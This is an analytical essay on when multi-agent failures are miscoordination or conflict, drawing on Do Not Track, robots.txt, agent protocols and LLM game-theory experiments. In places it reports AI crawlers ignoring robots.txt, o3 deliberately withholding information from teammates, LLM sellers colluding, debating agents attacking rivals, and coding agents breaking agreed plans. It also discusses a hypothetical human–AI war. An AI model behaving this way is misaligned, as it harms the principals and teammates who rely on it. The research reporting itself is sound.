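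Clearer wording also did not bring wide adoption. The final specification defines tracking, roughly as collecting data about a person's activity across unrelated sites and using it elsewhere. In April 2016, the companion document on compliance became a Candidate Recommendation, a late draft that W3C publishes for developers to try. Sites then had more than two and a half years to adopt it before the group closed. Many companies had probably lost interest by 2016, so this doesn't isolate the effect of clarity, but it suggests that vagueness was not the only obstacle.

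Tene and Hughes also blame the process. W3C is mainly a technical body run by engineers, and it was poorly prepared to settle a policy fight among lawyers and lobbyists. A better forum might have reached an agreement sooner, but it would still have needed to give the advertising industry a reason to accept one.

Arvind Narayanan, who helped design the signal, thought the threat of federal legislation had briefly supplied that reason. In a comment reproduced by Stanford CIS, he said the threat got advertising companies to negotiate, but once it faded, the long negotiations helped them by making the industry look self-regulating. In another comment, quoted on the forum Tildes, he argued that the talks could have succeeded only if failure had been worse for the industry than a deal. Narayanan was on the privacy advocates' side, but ClickZ, an advertising trade publication, also attributed the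 failure to misaligned interests.

This explanation raises the question of whether the failure counts as conflict. Under Hammond and colleagues' definition, it does only if some available outcome would have been better for everyone. If websites could track people indefinitely without harming themselves, no deal would have left them better off. A deal could have benefited both sides only if websites also suffered without one, for instance because people who could not refuse tracking installed ad blockers. A site earns nothing from a blocked advertisement, so it would have been better off showing those people untargeted ones.

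### A similar signal with a law behind it

Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, works in almost the same way. The browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to its requests. The main difference is that California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to treat this signal as an instruction not to sell or share the person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle allegations that included ignoring the signal. In 2025 Tractor Supply, a chain of farm and garden shops, paid $1.35 million in a case that also involved the signal.

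The law has not produced full compliance. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (2025), sent the signal to thousands of sites and checked whether the sites' own privacy records changed. In December 2023, 44% of the sites they judged subject to the law opted visitors out in every privacy record the site used. A fine does little to deter a site that thinks the regulator is unlikely to notice a violation.

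Comparing the two signals doesn't isolate the effect of fines, because California's law also defined what Global Privacy Control means. But it does show that the technology was not what held Do Not Track back. A legal duty also makes it less important to prove that each user chose the setting. The Brave and DuckDuckGo browsers send Global Privacy Control by default, as Microsoft's browser did with Do Not Track, but a covered business in California can't dismiss the signal for that reason.

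### Robots.txt and AI crawlers

The robots.txt standard worked reasonably well until the parties' interests changed. Robots.txt is a file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors, known as crawlers, should not fetch. Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version, RFC 9309, in 2022. RFC 9309 states that the rules are not a form of access authorization. A crawler that ignores them can still fetch the pages.

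The major search engines generally followed the file anyway. They gained little from listing pages that owners wanted to hide, and they depended on owners' willingness to be listed. Owners wanted the visitors that search engines sent. AI companies also want pages as training data or material for answers, and people who read an AI answer may never visit the site. In June 2025 the network company Cloudflare reported that Google's crawler fetched 14 pages for each visitor Google sent to a site, compared with 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers, and its method misses some visits from apps, but the differences are too large for these facts to explain fully.

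Kim, Bock and colleagues varied the robots.txt rules on their own university's websites to test compliance, and studied 130 self-declared bots over 40 days (*Scrapers Selectively Respect Robots.txt Directives*, 2025). Bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. Stricter rules deny a crawler more pages, which would explain the lower compliance. Confusion would not explain it, because a complete ban is at least as easy to understand as a partial one. The results come from one institution, however, and other websites may attract different bots.

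TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots for access, estimated that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits from alarm about such figures. Some of the increase may also reflect a dispute over what robots.txt covers, since some AI companies argue that an agent fetching a page at a user's request is not a crawler. Bots can also give false names, which makes it hard to tell which company broke a rule.

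Some unwanted crawling happens because nobody has objected. In *Somesite I Used to Crawl* (2025), Liu, Luo and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for controls on crawling, but many didn't know about robots.txt or couldn't edit it on the platforms that hosted their work. Better tools would help them state their wishes but wouldn't affect crawlers that already ignore clear instructions.

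The IETF is trying to make those instructions more precise. In 2025 it set up the AI Preferences working group to define a vocabulary for owners to allow some uses of their content and refuse others, and a way to attach these preferences to web pages or robots.txt. Technical enforcement is outside the group's scope. The group originally planned to finish the specifications by August 2025, but participants were still arguing then over which uses to distinguish. As with "tracking", the choice of categories affects who gains. For example, if a single category covered both AI training and AI search, a publisher could not refuse one while allowing the other.

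### Blocking, payment and lawsuits

Many publishers have turned to measures that change what a crawler gains. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites and introduced a system that lets owners charge for each page fetched. A crawler that doesn't pay gets an error message instead of the page. Blocking makes it harder to ignore the owner's wishes, and payment benefits both sides when a page is worth more to the AI company than the owner's price. Both measures depend on recognising crawlers, so disguised ones may still get through.

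Larger publishers have negotiated directly or gone to court. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) counts about 280 licensing deals between copyright owners and AI companies by April 2026, and cites a tally of 97 copyright lawsuits against AI companies in the United States. OpenAI's agreement with the newspaper publisher News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million. Most of these disputes concern copyright in general, so they are not evidence that robots.txt itself failed, but they show how much money was at stake in a choice that the file left to the crawler.

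Courts don't necessarily give robots.txt legal force. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had illegally bypassed an access control by ignoring the file. He compared the file to a sign asking people to stay off a lawn. Ziff Davis's other copyright claims did not depend on that point.

### What agent protocols leave open

Protocols for AI agents could repeat this pattern if people expect them to settle disputes as well as carry messages. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined five protocols as they stood in June 2026. These were the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Agent2Agent (A2A), IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, the Agent Network Protocol (which routes messages between agents), and the Ethereum proposal ERC-8004. They looked for six features that a group of agents might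 need to make decisions together: rules of membership, structured debate, voting, a record of dissent, escalation to a human, and an audit trail.

None of the five protocols had built-in support for voting, recording dissent or escalation to a human. Across all six features, no protocol scored above 2 out of 12. Kang and Diponegoro give the example of five agents deciding whether a company's system meets legal requirements. One agent objects that nobody has shown that the stored data is encrypted. The agents then vote in secret, and the system refers the decision to a manager if their average confidence is below 0.6. Existing protocols could carry all these messages, but they would not identify one as a vote or check who was entitled to cast it.

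Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, MCP lets a server ask the user for information, but Kang and Diponegoro do not count this as escalation because it doesn't refer a group decision to someone with authority. Their five protocols also overlap, since IBM's had already merged into A2A. They note that developers could add the missing features to A2A as extensions, but they found nobody had done so.

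More importantly, the analysis excludes incentives and payment, which its authors assign to a separate layer, so a protocol could score 12 out of 12 without giving agents any reason to comply with an agreement. Voting could help with a distribution problem by choosing between two agreements when the agents can't decide for themselves. But if three agents outvote two others to limit everyone's use of a shared service, the two may still gain by exceeding the limit.

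### A protocol for agents with different principals

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents whose principals have no authority over each other. The paper argues that MCP and A2A assume a single principal controls every agent. This overstates the case against A2A, which lets one company's agent hand work to another's, but A2A has no rule for when two independent agents want to change the same thing.

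Their main example involves two engineers whose agents edit the same program. One agent wants to fix a security flaw in two files, and the other wants to reorganise those files and a third. Under MPAC, they would proceed as follows:

1. Each agent announces what it plans to change before changing it.
2. A coordinating program compares the plans and reports any overlap.
3. Each agent accepts or disputes the other's claim and can give reasons.
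4. If they can't agree, the dispute can go to an arbiter, who may be a person.
5. If nobody decides in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed files and rejects further changes to them.

In one trial, two agents built on Claude, Anthropic's language model, independently said that the security fix should go first. The second agent then rebuilt its changes on top of the first agent's work. This was close to pure coordination because both principals wanted working software. Interests clashed more clearly in a trial with a family's agents, where one parent wanted to camp on the second day of a trip and the other wanted a small hotel. Their agents settled on the hotel that night and camping the next.

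Qian and colleagues also measured speed in a run where three agents reviewed related parts of a program. The review took 131.8 seconds when the agents worked one after another with a person mediating, and 27.4 seconds under MPAC. The time they spent waiting for each other or redoing work fell from 68.7 to 3.0 seconds. Much of the gain came from letting the agents work at the same time, which another coordination system might also have allowed. The run measured how quickly agents finish a common task, so it provides little evidence of how they behave when one gains at another's expense.

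MPAC goes beyond a message format. It has some power over such agents because the coordinator can refuse their changes, so an agent that ignores a ruling can't alter the shared files through it. But this power extends only to what the coordinator controls, and the parties have to agree on who runs it. In one of the demonstrations, two people worked on different machines and one of them hosted the coordinator, which is fine for colleagues but would be a poor arrangement for rivals.

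Freezing the files can also favour one side. If an agent's principal prefers the files as they are, the agent can dispute every proposed change and wait for the deadline. The freeze then gives the principal what it wanted, at least until an arbiter intervenes. The threat of a freeze encourages compromise only if both sides would lose from a freeze.

### Checking what agents say to each other

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) adds rules for the content of negotiations that agents conduct over A2A and MCP. A program placed between the agents checks each message before delivering it. For example, it sends back an offer made after the deadline and prevents one bidder in an auction from seeing another's bid.

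In the first task, two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. The first agent values each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, and the second has the opposite values. Splitting both goods equally gives a combined value of 300, while giving each agent all of the good it values more gives 400. The agents can therefore gain jointly, but each also wants a larger share. The table shows the results for two models from Meta's Llama family, with 30 runs per row.

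| Model | Rules | Runs ending in a deal | Average share of the best total, when they made a deal | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format and checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | None | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
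| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format and checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

With a fixed format, every run ended in a deal, but the improvement was smaller than it looks in the table. Two of the smaller model's three apparent failures were agreements that the experimenters' software had missed, so its real success rate without rules was about 97%. An equal split scores 75% with the values above, so most deals were probably not much better than that. Adding checks that reject invalid offers made the results less variable but barely changed the average, since the checks can't make an agent look for a better offer.

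The second task was an auction in which three agents valued an item at amounts such as 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so an agent can do no better than bid its true value. If it values the item at 90 and bids 100, it could beat a rival's bid of 95 and pay 5 more than the item is worth to it. If it bids only 75, it could lose to a bid of 80 and miss a gain of 10. The pricing rule, rather than the format of the bids, gives agents the incentive to be honest.

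The agent with the highest value won every auction. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value in all 30 of its winning bids, but Llama 3.1 did in only one, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. The message checks could not detect this because they cannot access an agent's true value. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a mechanism's theoretical guarantee doesn't automatically hold for language models. The inaccurate bids did no harm in these auctions, but they could have if the rivals' values had been closer.

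In a third task, three agents had to divide up five jobs, and they succeeded in only 1 of 24 runs. The researchers suspect that flaws in their own design contributed, as well as the difficulty of the task. Both models were small and well behind the strongest available by August 2026, so the results show that such checks can work but are weak evidence of how much newer agents would need them.

### A conflict labelled as miscoordination

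Designers are more likely to choose a standard if they mistake a clash of interests for a technical mismatch. Jurcys and Fenwick confuse the two in their paper on copyright. They imagine a market in which creators' agents negotiate licences with AI companies' agents, and they borrow the categories of miscoordination, conflict and collusion from Hammond and colleagues. They first define miscoordination as a failure among agents with roughly the same objectives. They then extend it to individually rational agents that reach a result worse for all of them than another they could have reached, and name the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of how this happens among people.

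That extension covers most of what Hammond and colleagues call conflict. In one example, a dozen agents request the same work, so the creator's agent raises the price and all the buyers refuse. Everyone would have preferred a moderate price to no deal, but they face a distribution problem because the creator wants a high price and the buyers want a low one.

In another example, the clash of interests looks more like a mismatch. A creator's agent offers a discount only after three refusals, and a buyer's agent walks away after two. If the licence costs 10 at first and 6 with the discount, and the buyer values it at 8, they miss a deal that would benefit both. A standard that makes agents publish their negotiating rules could fix this by letting the buyer know to wait, but other buyers would read the rule too. A buyer who values the licence at 12 would have paid 10 at once, but will now refuse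 three times and pay 6. The creator loses 4 on each buyer like this and gains 6 on each buyer who would otherwise have left. Publishing the rule therefore pays only if there are fewer than three buyers of the first kind for every two of the second. If there are more, the creator has a reason to hide or misstate the rule.

The wrong label does less damage here than it could have, because Jurcys and Fenwick don't rely on standards alone. Their proposal has three layers. The first is existing law, which applies to the agents' contracts. The second is a set of technical rules for how agents negotiate, with disclosure requirements, records of each negotiation and access to typical licence terms. The third is institutions that oversee the market and can audit major operators' algorithms. Together, these layers could address a clash of interests as well as a mismatch.

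The label still matters when someone must decide which part to build first. Jurcys and Fenwick's discussion of miscoordination ends with a call for "coordination architectures", and a developer who read only that passage might build a message format and expect prices to settle. Their proposal also doesn't match each measure to a failure, which makes it hard to see how the measures might work against each other. For instance, publishing typical terms could help small creators ask for a fair price but also help large sellers keep prices high together.

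### When a standard has to come first

Standards can still help when interests conflict. An enforcer needs to know who acted, what they had agreed to and what they did, and a standard can supply all three in a form that a program can check. California could require compliance with Global Privacy Control because browsers had a uniform way to send the signal. Similarly, the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commits companies that sign it to follow robots.txt, so regulators can build on a file that most website operators already know how to write. In both cases, the standard defined the request, and the law or the code gave companies a reason to honour it.

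Even Do Not Track had some features that an enforcer could have used. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observed that once consensus had failed, the signal became a mechanism for transparency and enforcement. A website could publicly describe its tracking, and US law already allowed the Federal Trade Commission to act if that description deceived consumers. But this kind of enforcement applies only to companies that choose to make a statement, so those with the most to lose can avoid it by staying silent.

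An experiment with pricing agents supports the distinction between stating a rule and enforcing it. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested language-model sellers in a simulated market. Telling the agents in their prompts not to collude did not reliably reduce collusion. Public rules backed by monitoring and penalties did, lowering the collusion rate from 50% to 5.6%, according to Kang and Diponegoro. The penalties worked in a simulation where the experimenters could see every move, which is rarely possible in a real market.

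Standards can also delay enforcement. If Narayanan is right about Do Not Track, the appearance of progress in the working group weakened the case for legislation. A group drafting a standard for parties with opposed interests can reduce that risk by agreeing at the start who will enforce the standard, or by setting a date when a regulator will step in if the talks have failed. A deadline also makes stalling less attractive to a side that prefers no agreement.

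In *Tussle in Cyberspace* (2002), David Clark and colleagues used the word "tussle" for the continuing struggle over the internet among users, companies and governments with different interests. They argued that designers should write protocols that allow different outcomes in different places and let people choose whom they deal with. They warned that if designers try to fix one outcome in the protocol, parties who dislike it will distort the protocol or work around it.

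They also advised keeping disputed functions separate from others, so that a fight over one doesn't disrupt the rest. Domain names, for example, help computers find each other but also contain trademarks, so legal disputes over brands affect a technical system. Robots.txt has a similar weakness when one crawler collects pages for both search results and AI answers, because a publisher can't refuse one use without giving up the other. Separate crawler names for the two uses would give publishers that choice, but the company running the crawler would have to agree to it.

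Clark and colleagues recognised that offering choice is not enough when one party has to do work for another. Some internet protocols let users specify the route their data takes, but network operators have little reason to carry that traffic unless they are paid. They concluded that such a design must also provide for payment. An agent protocol could likewise include fields for a price, a deposit and an agreed arbiter, but the agents would still have to bargain over the terms, and somebody outside the protocol would have to hold the deposit.

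## What happens when miscoordination is treated as conflict?

A deposit and an arbiter are useful only if someone has an incentive to break the agreement. The two robots in the corridor have one owner and the same goal, so neither has that incentive. Suppose the owner mistakes their jams for stubbornness and programs a penalty that lowers both robots' scores whenever they block each other.

Each robot gets 1 for passing and −F for a jam, where F is the fine. If a robot assigns probability p to its partner keeping right, its expected payoff is p − F(1 − p) from keeping right and (1 − p) − Fp from keeping left. With or without the fine, the better choice is the side its partner is more likely to take. If nothing distinguishes one side from the other, the robots can do no better than toss coins. They jam half the time and average (1 − F)/2 each, which is 0.5 without a fine and −2 with a fine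 of 5. A single message, or a rule to keep right, prevents jams, so each robot averages 1 and neither is fined.

Robots that meet repeatedly can keep using whichever side worked last time. They jam once on average before they first get past each other, so the fine costs each robot an average of F and gives it no information beyond what it learned from the jam.

A fine only for keeping left would clear the corridor, but mainly because both robots would learn from it which side to take, and they could learn that from a free announcement. A fine for jams can also make agents willing to pay for a way to communicate. Suppose a message channel cost each robot 2 per meeting. Under a fine of 5, the robots would use it because their average payoff would be −1 with the channel and −2 without it. They wouldn't use it if there were no fine. Using the channel helps if jams also hurt others, such as workers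 waiting behind the robots. Otherwise, the fine leads each robot to spend 2 to gain 0.5.

### Contracts in the Stag Hunt

In theory, a contract can provide the reassurance that agents in a Stag Hunt need. Suppose the payoffs are those in the first section, and a contract requires an agent that plays B while its partner plays A to pay the partner 2. Each agent then does better by playing A, whatever its partner does.

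CoopEval (Tewolde et al.) includes a Stag Hunt as a baseline alongside its social dilemmas. Two agents that both hunt stag get 5 each. The table shows the average payoffs in the Stag Hunt, with the social dilemma results for comparison.

| Mechanism | Stag Hunt, all six models | Stag Hunt, GPT-4o | Stag Hunt, Qwen | Social dilemmas (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.67 | 3.25 | 3.56 | 0.07 |
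| Contracts | 4.33 | 3.53 | 3.53 | 0.80 |
| Mediation | 4.71 | 4.61 | 4.81 | 0.70 |
| Repetition | 4.79 | 4.38 | 4.94 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, fuller | 4.89 | 4.83 | 5.00 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, basic | 4.96 | 5.00 | 4.93 | 0.32 |

The mechanisms rank in almost exactly the reverse order in the Stag Hunt as in the social dilemmas. Contracts fell from best to worst, and reputation rose from worst to best. Contracts trail the other four mechanisms by a clear margin, but the differences among those four are small enough to be chance, since the experimenters ran each combination of models only three times. Contracts still helped the four stronger models, which averaged between 4.5 and 4.9 with them, but GPT-4o and Qwen did about as badly with contracts as with no mechanism.

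Tewolde and colleagues tentatively suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models to reason about. Before it can hunt, an agent has to propose, vote on and sign a contract, then work out how the payments change the game. With a reputation mechanism, it only has to notice that its partner has been hunting stag, which is probably enough to reassure it.

Contracts can also add a coordination problem. Agents facing several similar contracts would have had to guess which one the others would sign, so the experimenters had them choose one by vote.

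In the test that imitates users switching to better-scoring models, the Stag Hunt also differed from the social dilemmas. Switching raised the Stag Hunt average to the full 5 points without any mechanism.

### What enforcement costs when nobody means to cheat

When agents are tempted to cheat, the cost of enforcement buys compliance. Agents that merely failed to match bear the same costs for nothing.

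Treating miscoordination as conflict can cause delay. CoopEval's contracts turned one decision into four, which is tolerable in a negotiation but not for two vehicles about to meet. Monitoring also takes work, because somebody has to record each encounter and decide who was at fault. In a corridor jam, neither robot is at fault, so an arbiter can only blame one arbitrarily or punish both.

Monitoring can also change how people behave. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld let one player choose how much to give another. On average, people gave less when the other player required a small minimum than when that player left the amount up to them. Resentment is a plausible reason. Software may not resent being controlled, but the people who deploy it might.

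Deposits exclude agents whose principals are short of cash. Suppose an agent must post a bond of 2 for each open task and handles 1,000 tasks at a time. Its principal has to tie up 2,000 even if the agent never cheats. Construction has the same problem. US law requires builders to post bonds on larger federal contracts, and the Small Business Administration guarantees bonds for small firms that could not otherwise get them. When agents need a common convention, excluding some of them also hurts the rest, because fewer partners follow the convention.

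Some sanctions would remove what agents need to coordinate. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists possible penalties for agents caught colluding, including disabling their communication channels, removing their access to shared memory and revoking their tools. Cutting off communication makes sense against collusion, but if an owner imposed the same penalty on two robots after a jam, they would go back to choosing their moves at random.

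### When an accident looks like a betrayal

Retaliation can do more damage than a wasted fine, because it gives the other side something to retaliate against. Suppose two agents play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and both use tit-for-tat. They cooperate until one defects by mistake, perhaps because a message arrived late. In the next round, the second agent copies the defection while the first goes back to cooperating. The first agent then copies the second's retaliation, and they take turns defecting from then on.

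Only another mistake can end this alternation. It is equally likely to restore cooperation or to leave both agents defecting, and if both are defecting, another mistake starts the alternation again. Over a long game, they spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four outcomes. Each averages (2 + 0 + 3 + 1)/4, or 1.5, per round, the same as if they tossed a coin every round. Uninterrupted cooperation would give them 2.

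Making mistakes rarer doesn't improve the long-run average. If each agent errs once in 100 rounds, spells of cooperation and spells of retaliation each last about 50 rounds. At one error in 1,000, both last about 500 rounds. In a short game, rarer mistakes help because the game will probably end before the first one.

A more forgiving strategy recovers most of the payoff lost to errors. If each agent overlooks one defection in four and otherwise plays tit-for-tat, the average payoff at a 1% error rate rises from 1.5 to about 1.96. An agent that always defected against this strategy would get about 1.5, so it would still do better by cooperating. But if the agents overlooked three defections in four, an agent that always defected would get about 2.5, more than it would get by cooperating.

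Another repair is contrition, in which an agent that knows it defected by mistake accepts one retaliation without striking back, and cooperation resumes. This fails if the partner mistook cooperation for defection, because then neither agent thinks it did anything wrong. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod found that both generosity and contrition worked well against a varied set of strategies.

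The agents' interests conflict throughout, but they misread an accident as deliberate cheating. An apology doesn't prove it was an accident, because an agent that cheated on purpose could send the same one. The agents therefore have to limit their forgiveness, whereas robots in a corridor can overlook every jam without risk.

Experiments differ on how readily language models retaliate. In CoopEval's reputation games, agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, even though some of the partners' defections may have been justified punishment. Fontana and colleagues (2025), cited by Tewolde and colleagues, found that older models were more forgiving than people in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

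*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) examined a public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. The study found no cycle of revenge, since models punished in one round were no more likely to punish others in the next. But players that contributed more tended to receive more punishment, except with a 32-billion-parameter model. In people, the option to punish raises final-round contributions by about twelve tokens, but the models showed no such rise. Sanctions ought to help in a game of conflict like this one, so these results suggest that an owner shouldn't count on models to sanction the right agent in a team either.

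### Threats between states

The political scientist Robert Jervis described a similar problem among states in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). When a neighbour builds up its army, a state has to decide whether to threaten or reassure that neighbour. Jervis contrasted two models that imply opposite answers.

In the deterrence model, the neighbour is ambitious and tests the other side's resolve. A threat makes it back down, while a concession encourages it to ask for more. The standard example is the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia and he later seized more. In the spiral model, the neighbour arms out of fear. A threat confirms its fear, so it arms further, which alarms the state that made the threat. The usual example is the run-up to war in 1914.

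| Neighbour's motive | If the state threatens | If the state reassures |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | The neighbour backs down | The neighbour demands more |
| Fear | Both sides arm further | Tension falls |

Suppose the state would lose 4 from an arms race with a frightened neighbour, 10 from making concessions to an ambitious one, and nothing from the other two outcomes. If the neighbour is ambitious with probability q, the state's expected loss is 4(1 − q) if it threatens and 10q if it reassures. Threatening is the better policy when q is above two sevenths, or about 29%. A state that expects to lose a lot from concessions will therefore threaten neighbours that are probably only afraid.

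Experience may not correct the error, because a frightened neighbour and an ambitious one both respond to danger by arming. Jervis also pointed out that leaders who know they mean no harm tend to assume others know it too, so they take a neighbour's defensive measures as a sign of aggression.

Critics have questioned how often pure spirals happen. The historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had expansionist aims in 1914, which would make the model's main example a poor fit. Randall Schweller (1996), in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias*, objected that if every state wanted only security and knew this about the others, none would have anything to fear. A spiral therefore requires states to at least suspect that real aggressors exist, and Schweller thought political scientists had paid too little attention to those aggressors. The objection limits the model but doesn't refute it,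 because states do have reason to suspect one another.

Charles Glaser (1992) argued in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* that a state can be both greedy and afraid. Such a state may need deterring, but a threat can also make it more insecure and therefore more dangerous. This favours defences that would stop an attack without making it easier for the defender to launch one.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis had already worked out when such defences are available. That depends on whether defending is easier than attacking and whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. If both are true, a frightened state can build forts without alarming other states, and a state that buys tanks shows that it has aggressive aims.

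Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) explains how a state can prove that it is peaceful when words are not enough. It can make a concession that would not be worthwhile for an aggressive state. Suppose a peaceful state loses 1 by withdrawing tanks from a border, a state planning an invasion loses 6, and either gains 4 from being trusted. Only the peaceful state benefits overall from withdrawing, so the withdrawal is credible evidence of its intentions. Kydd interpreted Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War, which included large unilateral troop cuts, as signals of this kind.

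In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein draws on Jervis and other theorists of war to consider a future conflict between people and AI systems of comparable power. War destroys resources, so some settlement would leave both sides better off than fighting, and Goldstein asks what could prevent one. For example, the two sides might disagree about who would win, which is likely when AI capabilities are hard to measure. Better measurement would address that disagreement, while a threat might only add to the uncertainty.

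Another is a lack of focal points. Human armies can limit a war by sparing cities or stopping at a border, because each side has cities and borders. AI systems may have neither, so even if both sides wanted a limited war, they might find no limit that each expected the other to respect. Goldstein classes this as a commitment problem, but under the definitions used here it is also miscoordination within a conflict, and harsher threats would not help the sides find a limit. Goldstein suggests making the two sides more alike, possibly by giving AI systems physical territory. The argument is theoretical and concerns systems far more independent than the agents in current experiments.

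### Competition and rewards among agents on one team

An owner whose agents perform poorly may suspect them of not trying and make them compete. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how competition affects a group of models that discuss a task together. The main group consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. In the ordinary version, the models debated the task. In the competitive version, their prompts described a zero-sum game with a single winner and warned that the loser would be removed from the platform.

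The table shows results for three sets of tasks. Accuracy is the share of responses that contain the correct answer, and factuality is a score from 0 to 1 that a language model assigned after checking claims against search results.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | Competitive debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard factual questions | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Open-ended research questions | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 |
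| Persuasive essays | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 |

Competing agents exaggerated the merits of their own proposals, attacked those of others, and often drifted off topic. Competition did the most harm where there was no single correct answer. The drop in accuracy on factual questions was small and could be due to chance.

Adding a neutral judge that commented on each proposal reduced the hostile behaviour and improved factuality, but accuracy on the factual questions fell further, to 0.10. In another version, the agents voted on which proposal was worst. This also reduced hostility overall, but as the rounds went on and agents were eliminated, more of the remaining agents gave rivals bad reviews to protect themselves.

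The competitive prompt gave each agent a stake in the others' failure, so the experiment shows how an owner can create a conflict in a team that had none. It doesn't show what would happen if the owner described the agents as rivals without changing their goal.

Rewards for individual agents can nevertheless help a team with a shared goal. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of the same model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each needed four pieces of information. Other agents held most of the pieces, and a public directory listed who had what. Sending a piece was free, and the sender kept a copy. They told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks by always asking for information, always answering requests and submitting finished work immediately.

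Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that total and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, while the smaller o3-mini reached 50%. To find out why, the experimenters automated one side of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% when software answered every request, but only 15% when software made every request and o3 just had to answer. The model could do the work but often didn't send what others needed. Its written reasoning also contained explicit decisions to withhold information, though that is weaker evidence.

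The evidence is less clear for o3-mini, which Yadav and colleagues also describe as uncooperative. It answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary version, yet its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. Automating the requests must have changed its behaviour in some other way, perhaps because it received many more of them.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite difficulty, reaching 86% when it only had to answer requests but 26% when it had to make them. Explicit instructions on what to ask for, send and submit roughly doubled the output of models that struggled to carry out the task. A bonus worth about 10% for each truthful reply helped models that withheld information.

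The instructions alone were not enough, even though the agents nominally shared one goal. Sending information earned an agent nothing for itself, and some models acted as if their own revenue mattered more than the group's. The bonus worked by making it slightly profitable to send information, and it did not reward any agent for another's failure. Yadav and colleagues also tried hiding how many tasks each agent had completed. This helped some models, apparently by making the work seem less competitive, but it deprived some of the stronger ones of useful information about the group's progress.

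## How can one find out which remedy a failure needs?

The number of tasks a team completes doesn't show why it fell short. In the information-sharing experiment by Yadav and colleagues, teams of o3-mini and teams of DeepSeek-R1 both completed about half of the possible tasks, so an owner who saw only the totals would have treated them alike. When software made every request, o3-mini's completion rate fell to 17% and DeepSeek-R1's rose to 71%. When software answered every request instead, o3-mini's rate was 92% and DeepSeek-R1's was 76%. The experimenters had to intervene to find that the models were failing at different points.

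Different games can also produce the same failure rate. For *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 wrote 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each based on one of six simple games. In one scenario, two defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Fifteen models then recommended an action for each side. Their recommendations produced the highest total payoff in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios and 47% of the Battle of the Sexes scenarios. But either side would gain by breaking an agreement only in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

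A description of the situation may not settle the question either. Cobben and colleagues took their scenarios from a public database of AI risks. GPT-5.1 classified 604 of these risks as involving several actors with a strategic choice, and matched each to three of the six games on average. Its instructions encouraged it to include every plausible game, which probably raised the average. When scenarios stated what each side stood to gain or lose, two of the researchers classified 26 of 30 the same way. The information missing from the original descriptions was therefore mostly about preferences, and a log of actions doesn't contain it either.

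### Refusals that look like mistakes

In an invented example, the purchasing agents of two bakeries can get a discount on flour by ordering together. They negotiate through the supplier's order form, which has fields for quantity and delivery day but no room for messages. If both order in full for the same day, each bakery saves $500 a month. If only one agent cuts its order to buy cheaper flour elsewhere, its bakery gains $700, while the other has to take the surplus and loses $200. If both cut back, or the days don't match, neither bakery saves anything.

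Suppose an agent orders too little flour and says it misread kilograms as pounds. An honest agent and a dishonest one could both say this, so the explanation doesn't show whether the mistake was real. A better test is to change what the agent gains from ordering too little. If the error appears only when flour is cheap elsewhere, the agent is probably not misreading the units. The supplier could also convert the units automatically and see whether the agent still orders too little and gives another reason.

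A broken promise is equally ambiguous. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of coding agents to add different features to the same program. The researchers had written a version containing both features, so they knew the two were compatible. A pair succeeded only if both features worked. The agents still broke explicit promises and ignored plans they had agreed on, although they gained nothing by doing so.

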